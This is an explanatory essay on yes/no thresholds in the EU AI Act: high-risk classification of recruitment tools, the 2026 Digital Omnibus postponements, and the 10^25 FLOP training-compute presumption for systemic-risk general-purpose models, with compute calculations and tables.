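# Threshold classifications in AI law and the room they leave for graduated regulation

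## What is a threshold classification, and what is a graduated response?

A threshold classification is a yes-or-no legal test that determines which set of rules applies. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) contain many of them, such as tests for whether a system is high-risk or whether a practice is unlawful. A graduated response instead increases duties or orders in steps, according to the risk or the seriousness of a breach.

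Two pieces of recruitment software show how much can depend on a threshold classification. One extracts information from the CVs that arrive for a vacancy and files it in a database that recruiters can search. The other reads the same CVs and also scores the applicants, perhaps producing a "top 5". Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, the ranking tool is high-risk and will be subject to the Act's main duties from 2 December 2027, including risk management, data quality checks and technical documentation. The filing tool is exempt from those duties. Its maker only has to write down why the tool is not high-risk and register the tool in an EU database.

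Both cases appear in the European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples from its draft guidelines. The Commission reasons that filing is a narrow procedural task with no material effect on who gets hired, whereas recruiters rely on the ranking as a main input. Their freedom to override it does not change the classification. The Commission also compares two even more similar tools, which do much the same matching but differ in who controls them. A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who alone sees the results, is outside the high-risk list, while one that matches people to vacancies for an employment agency is high-risk.

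### Lines, rules and standards

How precise a test is doesn't depend on how many possible answers it has. A bright line is a test precise enough to apply with little judgment, such as a number or a closed list. The EU's test for the most capable AI models starts from a bright line of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step.

The exemption for the CV-filing tool also has two possible answers, but applying it takes judgment rather than calculation. In the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system on the list escapes high-risk status if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The text names four kinds of task that can qualify, but someone still has to decide whether a given product fits. Precise rules can also produce more than two outcomes. Income tax bands, for example,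 have exact boundaries and together make a graduated scheme.

Lawyers draw a related distinction between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what people must do, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, leaves that for someone to judge in each case. Many provisions mix the two. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Where a system has some other purpose, the ban applies only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Whether this yes/no ban applies can therefore depend on a standard.

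Any threshold used as a proxy for risk will misclassify some cases, either by catching harmless ones (over-inclusion) or by missing dangerous ones (under-inclusion). EU lawmakers have acknowledged both problems. In the 2026 amendment, they accepted that the Act's old definition of a "safety component" risked making systems high-risk without good reason, so they excluded systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or similar ends, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. They also recognised that bias can do damage outside the high-risk class, for example in software that scores applications for public permits. The amendment allows companies to process sensitive personal data under strict conditions to look for such bias, but that provision does not require them to look for it.

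### The EU AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, and the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents four levels of risk for AI systems:

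- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these practices outright. The Commission counts nine, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High risk. These systems may go on sale if they meet the Act's main duties. A system can enter this class through EU product-safety law (Annex I of the Act) or through a list of sensitive uses (Annex III), such as exam scoring, credit scoring and recruitment.
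- Limited risk. Transparency duties apply, such as marking synthetic images, audio, video and text.
- Minimal or no risk. This is everything else, and the Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The pyramid simplifies the law. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, because legal scholars have argued that "limited risk" is not a distinct one. Transparency duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so they are not confined to one level. Even the bottom level carries some obligation, because Article 4 requires every provider and deployer of an AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty is light, and since the 2026 amendment the Act makes explicit that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

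The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are an example. All providers of these models have a basic set of duties. Providers of systemic-risk models, the class with the most advanced capabilities, have extra duties, including evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (Commission guidance, hosted by PPC Land, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria.

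Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses a system under its own authority. The definitions, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, exclude personal, non-professional use. A company that sells a CV-ranking tool is therefore a provider, and an employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

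National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act for most AI systems. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises systems that a model's developer, or a company in the same group, builds on that model, and systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that EU law designates. There are exceptions for areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. Identical products can have different supervisors. For example, a national authority supervises a CV-ranking tool that a start-up builds on a licensed model, but the AI Office supervises the same tool if the model's own developer sells it.

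### The Digital Omnibus on AI and the dates now in force

The 2026 amendment is called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk duties were due to start, and its best-known effect was to postpone them. The European Union gave two main reasons: the technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

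The Omnibus also added two bans, simplified paperwork for smaller companies and widened the AI Office's role. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the resulting dates, of which these matter most here:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original eight bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
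| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

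Lawmakers postponed all the high-risk requirements and obligations for Annex III systems by sixteen months. They could have let the duties that are cheaper to comply with start on time and delayed only those that depend on missing standards. As a result, all of these duties will begin to apply to the CV-ranking tool on the same day.

### Scope, duty and remedy

A yes/no test can sit at three different places in a law, and much confusion about "all-or-nothing" regulation comes from running them together.

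The test may decide scope, meaning who or what a set of rules covers. For example, the high-risk rules cover the agency's vacancy-matching tool but not the jobseeker's.

A threshold classification may decide which duties apply to those already covered by a law. Every provider of a general-purpose model already has duties under the AI Act, and crossing 10^25 FLOP triggers the presumption that adds the systemic-risk duties.

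A threshold classification may also determine the remedy, meaning what an authority may order. A statute might, for example, let a regulator withdraw an unlawful product from sale but give it no milder power. The AI Act is more flexible. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can make a company's own commitments binding, order the company to fix a problem within a set period, or impose penalties that accumulate daily. Member states' enforcement measures may include warnings.

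Foreclosure occurs when the way the law has classified something makes an intermediate measure legally unavailable. A threshold classification forecloses a graduated response only if no intermediate measure survives at any of the three places. The recruitment examples do not clearly meet this demanding condition. The CV-filing tool is on the favourable side of the threshold, but its provider must still document and register it, and a national authority can ask for the documentation. This is a weak intermediate measure, because it lets an authority check the provider's reasoning but does not oblige anyone to test the tool on real applications.

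The requirements for high-risk systems vary more than the single label suggests. Gasiola and colleagues point out that they scale with a system's intended purpose and its concrete risks. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, supply simpler technical documentation. This second adjustment reflects what a company can afford, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its product is.

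Of the three places, scope is where a mistake is hardest to repair, because duties and remedies usually attach only to what a law covers. Even a regulator with a full range of sanctions can do little about a system outside that scope. But other laws may fill the gap. For example, an employer that discriminates in hiring breaks EU equality law whichever software it used.

### The case for lines and the case against them

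The first argument for a sharp threshold is certainty. A developer that can count its training compute, or find its product on a list, knows its legal obligations before it spends money. A threshold also means that a regulator with few staff does not have to argue every case from the beginning.

Threshold classifications may also be harder for companies to influence than case-by-case decisions. Companies gain when their products land in a lower class, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that assess their own systems manipulate the measurable features to get a low result. They found that neither the Act's impact assessment nor later Commission guidelines set out a method for calculating risk, which leaves a lot of room for such manipulation. An official who decides case by case has to deal with each company's arguments for a lower class separately, while changing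 a threshold classification requires a public act. The European Commission can change the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold, but the Parliament or the Council can block the change.

A threshold does not guarantee either advantage. Certainty requires people to know where the threshold is, and the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification were due by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page shows that it was still collecting comments on a draft in July. The Omnibus shows that lawmakers can also postpone the consequences of a classification without changing the threshold.

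Critics argue that a test with two answers discards information about risk. The Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines the probability of harm with its severity, and both come in degrees. Some invented figures show how a choice between all the duties and none can lead to too little regulation or too much. Suppose the full set of duties for a product would cost 100 and prevent harm worth 60, while a single bias test would cost 10 and prevent harm worth 40. A regulator limited to all or none will sensibly impose none, and society forgoes the test's net gain of 30. Now suppose the product is more dangerous, so that the full duties would prevent harm worth 110 and the bias test 90. The regulator will impose all the duties for a net gain of 10, although the test alone would have yielded 80.

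Defenders of thresholds can dispute two of the example's assumptions. The first is that the law cannot require the bias test alone. Whether that is true depends on the duties and remedies that remain on each side of the threshold. The second is that the regulator has accurate figures. In practice, much of the information comes from the company, and a regulator with ten possible measures and bad information may choose worse than a regulator with only two measures.

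## What changes when the EU classes an AI system as high-risk?

Article 6 of the AI Act separates high-risk AI systems from all others, and most of the Act's duties for AI systems depend on this classification. The provider classifies its own product before it goes on sale by answering a series of yes/no questions. The first is whether the product is an AI system as the Act defines it. The next is whether it falls into the high-risk class, either through product-safety law or through the list of sensitive uses. If it falls in through the list, the provider must also determine whether one of four exemptions applies and whether the system profiles people, which rules out any exemption.

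The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, is the most detailed guide to these questions. The Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to a software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*. No final version seems to have come out by early December. The final text will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from it, so a provider that departs from it will need to document good reasons.

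### Two routes into the class

The product-safety route covers AI in goods that EU law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. According to the European Commission's summary, the AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the legal requirements. An AI system that stops a lift's doors from closing on passengers could therefore be high-risk, while one that only predicts which floor will be busiest would not be.

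The condition about an outside check does not always rule out self-assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own goods if they follow official technical standards, and the European Union confirmed in the 2026 amendment that manufacturers keep this choice when a product contains high-risk AI. They must then also follow standards, or substitute specifications, that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI. Most of those standards do not exist yet, so the choice will be of little use unless they are ready before the duties start in August 2028.

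The other route to high-risk status is the list in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system can be high-risk by this route only if its specific use is named under one of these areas, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive.

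Some entries on the high-risk list depend on who uses a system as well as on what it does. An accounting firm, for example, may run software to detect money laundering because the law requires it to check. The Commission places that software outside the law-enforcement entry because the firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police. Similarly, the credit-scoring entry covers systems that rate individuals but not those that rate companies from their balance sheets.

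### The provider's description of its own product

Both routes depend on what a system is for, and the provider largely determines that. The amended Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

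This gives providers a reason to describe their products vaguely, or to exclude sensitive uses in the small print while advertising them elsewhere. The European Commission tries to prevent both. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the product's marketing promotes it.

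The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk. It notes that many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which relate to the Annex III list. The presumption could cover an assistant that hardly any employer uses for hiring, just because a brochure mentions human resources. Rewriting a brochure is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk duties, so the draft may affect providers' marketing more than how customers use the systems.

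A customer that changes a system's intended purpose, and thereby makes it high-risk, takes over the provider's obligations. An employer could do this by setting up a general assistant to rank applicants. The original provider would normally have to help by sharing documentation and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, however, it owes no such help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on when responsibility passes along the supply chain. Until they appear, it will be hard to say how much a customer must adapt a system to become responsible for it.

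### Four exemptions, and the profiling rule

A system on the Annex III list is exempt if its intended task fits any one of four descriptions. The European Commission gives examples of each:

- A narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for, or detecting duplicate documents.
- Improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a text that someone has drafted. A system that proposes a substantially different result does not qualify.
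- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- A preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding on a benefit claim.

These exemptions are not available on the product-safety route. On the Annex III route, they are the only way to avoid high-risk classification. Promising that a person will review the output is not enough on its own, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems. Such oversight can support an exemption only by helping to show that the system's task fits one of the four descriptions.

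The legal text ties the exemptions to the absence of a "significant risk of harm", but in the Commission's reading nobody has to measure that risk. A system only has to fit one of the exemption descriptions, even if some risk remains. The Commission does want providers to read those descriptions narrowly and in light of whether the system's output would materially influence a decision. A system that sorts documents into fixed folders qualifies, but one that scores them or labels some of them "useful" does not.

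A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. If several modules together shape a decision about a person, the Commission classifies them as one system. It treats AI agents that work through linked actions the same way.

A system that profiles people cannot use any of the four exemptions. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment about them. The rule affects only systems that are already on the Annex III list, so an online shop's recommendation engine does not become high-risk by profiling customers.

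Two tools for auditing recruitment show the rule's effect. One looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data, and is exempt from high-risk classification. The other looks for departures from company policy and evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who held the interviews in the process. This evaluation is profiling, so the tool is high-risk, although it would otherwise have qualified for the same exemption. The degree of profiling makes no difference, so a light evaluation of a few recruiters has the same legal effect as a detailed psychological profile of every applicant.

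### Three hiring tools compared

Suppose an employer buys three AI tools to fill one vacancy. The first schedules interviews. It compares calendars, proposes times, sends reminders and passes on requests for sign-language interpretation. The European Commission considers this purely logistical and exempts it as a narrow procedural task.

The second is the CV-filing tool from the start of the previous section. The Commission exempts it too, although the draft gives inconsistent grounds, calling the work a narrow procedural task but citing the paragraph on preparatory tasks. Either ground would be enough. The third tool, which scores and ranks the applicants, is high-risk. Because it evaluates individuals from their personal data, the profiling rule would block an exemption in any case.

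The table shows what the Act requires for each tool once the high-risk rules apply. The duties fall on the provider unless otherwise noted.

| Duty | Scheduler | CV organiser | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff in understanding AI (provider and employer) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write down why the system is exempt | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |
| Register in the EU database | Short entry | Short entry | Fuller entry |
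| Manage risks throughout the system's life | No | No | Yes |
| Check the quality of data, including for bias | No | No | Yes |
| Prepare technical documentation and build in automatic logs | No | No | Yes |
| Supply instructions and design for human oversight | No | No | Yes |
| Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |
| Run a quality management system | No | No | Yes |
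| Complete a conformity assessment before sale | No | No | Yes, by the provider itself |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Assign competent overseers, keep logs, and inform workers and applicants (employer) | No | No | Yes |

The written assessment for an exempt tool can be short. It states the tool's purpose and explains why the tool is on the list, which exemption applies and why, and why the tool does no profiling. The ranking tool's conformity assessment is much larger, but the provider carries it out without an outside body. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can need an external assessor.

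A "No" in the table refers only to the AI Act. Data protection law still covers the applicants' information, and the Act's separate transparency rules may require a scheduler that chats with applicants to disclose that it is an AI system.

Some products are close to the boundary. Unlike the CV organiser, a tool that searches a CV database against the recruiter's own criteria and produces a shortlist is high-risk. The Commission treats a tool that writes job descriptions as exempt if the recruiter supplies the required qualifications, but as high-risk if the tool works them out itself.

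The reasoning in both cases is that the high-risk tool has more influence on who gets the job. That is plausible when the tools work as intended, but less so when they fail. If the CV organiser misreads foreign degrees, recruiters who search by degree will never see those applicants. The harm could resemble that of a biased ranking but would be harder to notice, because no applicant receives a low score that someone could question.

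### Duties that vary within the class

Risk management is the high-risk duty that most clearly varies with the product. The provider must identify the risks its own system poses, take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider of software for selecting apprentices will therefore do different work from a provider of software for border checks. The Act also ties human oversight to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

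Other adjustments depend on the provider's size. The quality management system, a company's written procedures for complying with the Act, must be proportionate to the size of the organisation, but every provider must still keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. Small and medium-sized companies may also simplify certain elements of the system, which only microenterprises could do before the 2026 amendment. The option is not available to companies that have partner or linked enterprises, for example because a larger company owns a substantial share of them.

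These provisions reduce what a provider must do under a duty, but they do not remove the duty. In the previous section's invented example, the Act requires bias checks for the ranking tool, as part of the full set of duties, but not for the CV organiser. An authority that thought a single bias test worthwhile for the organiser would not find one among the duties of an exempt system. It would have to show that the organiser belonged in the high-risk class, and every other duty would then apply too.

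### How much certainty does the list provide?

Defenders of a closed list say that it lets companies know whether their systems are high-risk. Before the Act became law, the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, examined this using 106 AI systems from various company functions. *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

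The figure is now mainly of historical interest because the study used a draft of the Act and appeared three years before the Commission's examples. The study also used systems chosen by its researchers, so the results are not an estimate for companies in general. They do show that a list can leave a lot of doubt when its entries are phrases such as "recruitment or selection" that nobody has yet interpreted.

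The draft guidelines should reduce that doubt. For recruitment and selection, the European Commission assesses twenty kinds of product and finds nine high-risk, six outside the list and five on it but exempt. A company whose product resembles one of them has a fairly clear answer. But the draft has about 450 numbered paragraphs, and a small company must find the ones that matter to it. Companies also had no official examples until May 2026, less than three months before the Annex III duties were originally due to start.

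The legal scholar Martin Ebers raises a more basic objection in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that closed, predefined categories are not truly risk-based, because they settle the classification in advance instead of assessing the risk in each case. The Commission's reading of the exemptions supports this point, since a provider asks which kind of task its system performs, and nobody estimates how likely or severe the harm would be at any stage of the classification.

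The list is also slow to cover new dangers. The Commission reviews it every year and can add uses, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.

One argument for the list is that assessing each case would require information nobody has before a product is on sale. This is convincing for products that clearly fall within an entry, such as a CV-ranking tool, whose provider needs no data to learn that it is high-risk. The argument is weaker for borderline products, where the classification depends on whether an output "materially influences" a decision. Providers apply this standard to their own products, although authorities can later correct and penalise a wrong classification.

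The exemptions therefore make the list more accurate but its application somewhat less certain. Without them, the interview scheduler would be subject to the same requirements as the ranking tool. Lawmakers could have accepted that result to keep the certainty, but it would have been hard to defend as a response to risk.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The 2026 amendment mainly changed the classification on the product-safety route, leaving the Annex III list and the four exemptions as they were. Under the new definition of a "safety component", a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The amendment also excluded products that need an outside check solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

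The new definition is narrower, but perhaps not by much, because a component whose failure would endanger people still counts. Software that adjusts a lift's speed to save energy would remain a safety component if a malfunction could injure a passenger. The change most clearly benefits providers of convenience features that can fail harmlessly. Many of them may have thought the old definition already excluded their features, in which case they gain mainly certainty rather than relief from obligations.

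Lawmakers made a larger change for machinery, moving it to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly and the product's own law governs the AI. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it finishes on time, manufacturers will face similar demands under that regulation.

Workers who operate the machines could still lose protection. The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the new machinery rules must reflect, including the technical requirements, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties and requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Other EU or national labour law may fill this gap, but the amendment does not require the Commission to fill it.

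Article 2(13), also new, comes closest to treating the high-risk duties separately. It allows the Commission to limit individual requirements for AI in regulated products where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify the systems and duties concerned by 2 August 2027. It can therefore lift duties one at a time, but only where they duplicate other law, and a low level of risk is not enough. The power does not cover systems that are high-risk through Annex III, so the provider of a modest ranking tool cannot benefit from it.

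Lawmakers kept registration for exempt systems but shortened the entry. Providers must still state which exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise why their system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is on sale. An outsider who looks up the CV organiser can therefore see which exemption its provider claims, but not the argument for it. Only authorities can properly check that argument, because they can request the full assessment.

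### Did the all-or-nothing design cause the delay?

In recital 40 of the amendment, EU lawmakers attribute the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems to delays in standards and national authorities. One might suspect that the postponement also happened because high-risk status brings so many duties at once, and lawmakers who could not introduce part of the regime had to delay all of it.

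The lack of agreed technical standards explains the delay to the technical requirements well, since a provider can hardly be sure that its ranking tool is accurate and robust enough before anyone has settled how to measure this. It explains less well the delay to an employer's duty to tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to assess them, because that duty doesn't depend on a technical standard.

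The Act's structure helps explain why lawmakers postponed both together. They postponed three blocks of provisions, one of which contains Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Until that rule applies, no system is classed as high-risk, so an employer's duty cannot apply either. To start that duty on time, lawmakers would have had to bring the classification into force early and delay the other duties one by one.

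The all-or-nothing design made a general delay the easiest option but did not require one, since the same amendment sets separate dates for the two routes to high-risk classification and for the new bans. The official reasons for the delay would probably have led to some postponement under any design, because a graduated law would also have needed standards and authorities, so the design mainly affected how much was postponed.

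The delay is permanent for some products, because the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The European Union has clarified that a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling copies of the same type and model. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 can therefore stay on sale, unchanged, without meeting any of the high-risk duties, while an identical tool launched a month later must meet all of them. Frequent updates may bring many older tools under the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private employer could keep using an unchanged older tool indefinitely.

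## How does training compute decide which models carry systemic-risk duties?

The postponement does not cover the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, and the Commission can already enforce them. The test for systemic-risk duties starts from how much computing was used to train a model, whereas the high-risk list classifies products by purpose.

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's site, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model creates only a rebuttable presumption, meaning the law assumes the model has such capabilities unless the affected party disproves it. The Digital Omnibus left the 10^25 figure unchanged.

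Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. No revised version seems to have come out by early December 2026.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, explains the usual estimate of training compute. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

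For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. The table also includes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and two small models that the Commission describes but does not name.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? |
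|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| Commission's Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| Mid-sized example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |

The formula is an approximation. For the Llama model, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more, according to Erben and colleagues. Providers can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that peak, this cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days, and one with 100,000 chips would take about three.

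The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. Although the threshold is exact in law, nobody can be sure which side of it a model is on when the estimate falls a little below it.

Providers must also decide which computing to count. The total includes the main training run and any fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). If a provider generates private training data with another model, it counts the computing for every sample, including those it discards. It does not count failed experiments, safety evaluations or the training of a larger model that its own model learns to imitate. The last exclusion matters because such imitation, known as distillation, can give a small model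 some of a larger one's abilities.

Some of these choices could easily have been different. Suppose a company merges ten separately trained models, each of which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Commission would count the training compute of all ten, for a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would have counted only the largest, leaving the merged model well below the threshold.

### The 10^23 line and the one-third test

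Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk class. The Act describes such models by their generality, without a numerical threshold, but the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the threshold after deciding that its smaller examples, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

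Developers can use this criterion for a quick answer, but it is only indicative, and the statutory definition can override it in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech, and the rules do cover an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot determine or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so it reaches the limit with much less compute than a competitor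 that knows the figure.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third test as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach. Companies that cross it have to document only their own changes and new data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, they also take on the full systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, like any other provider in that class.

A company can push a model over the 10^25 line without meeting the one-third test. If one developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2.1 × 10^24, the total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. The second company would therefore not normally become a provider, though the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make it one.

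### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Providers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring the total, because later training may push the model over the threshold.

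The provider can send arguments against the classification with its notification. It might argue that the model used a lot of compute but is not among the most advanced, and support this with actual or forecast benchmark results. The burden of proof is on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26.

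Erben and colleagues point out that a provider notifying before training has no model to test when preparing its rebuttal, although it could compare the planned design with existing models. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the rebuttal. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

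A model below 10^25 can enter the class through designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the authorities. The criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page reproduces, are:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use;
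- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The presumption about business users settles only one of these seven criteria. A popular but modest model doesn't automatically become a systemic-risk model, because the Commission still has to judge whether its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents. Reach can also matter because widespread use can make a model's flaws a systemic problem. The study *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* gives the example of biases in a model that many people use.

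The provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the designation after six months, if it has detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this procedure only for designated models. Providers whose models are classified because of their compute can argue against the classification when they notify the Commission.

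### Why safeguards do not remove a model from the class

The European Commission does not accept a provider's existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the systemic-risk class, because the underlying risks remain and someone must keep assessing and mitigating them. For example, a provider that concedes its model is among the most advanced cannot have it excluded by arguing that strong filters and monitoring stop it from helping people carry out cyberattacks and so leave no systemic risk.

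The provider can still count the filters towards its duty to mitigate systemic risks, but safeguards do not affect whether the duties apply. If one company has spent years on safety and another with an equally capable model has done nothing, both have the same four duties, although the first has less left to do to meet them.

Keeping a model in the class despite its safeguards makes sense. If safeguards took it out, the provider would no longer have a systemic-risk duty to maintain them, and the Commission would have to bring the model back in whenever they failed. The rule also saves the Commission from judging, often before training has finished, whether safeguards that may not yet exist will work. But it weakens providers' incentive to make their models safer, since they cannot escape the evaluations and incident reports however safe their models are.

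The distinction is less clear for measures that make a model less capable. For example, a provider might leave material on dangerous subjects out of the training data. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that can be relevant to a model's capabilities, so in principle this omission could support an argument that the model is not among the most advanced. It would rarely be enough, because a model that knows little about viruses may still match the leading models at most other tasks.

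### Are the duties above the line graded?

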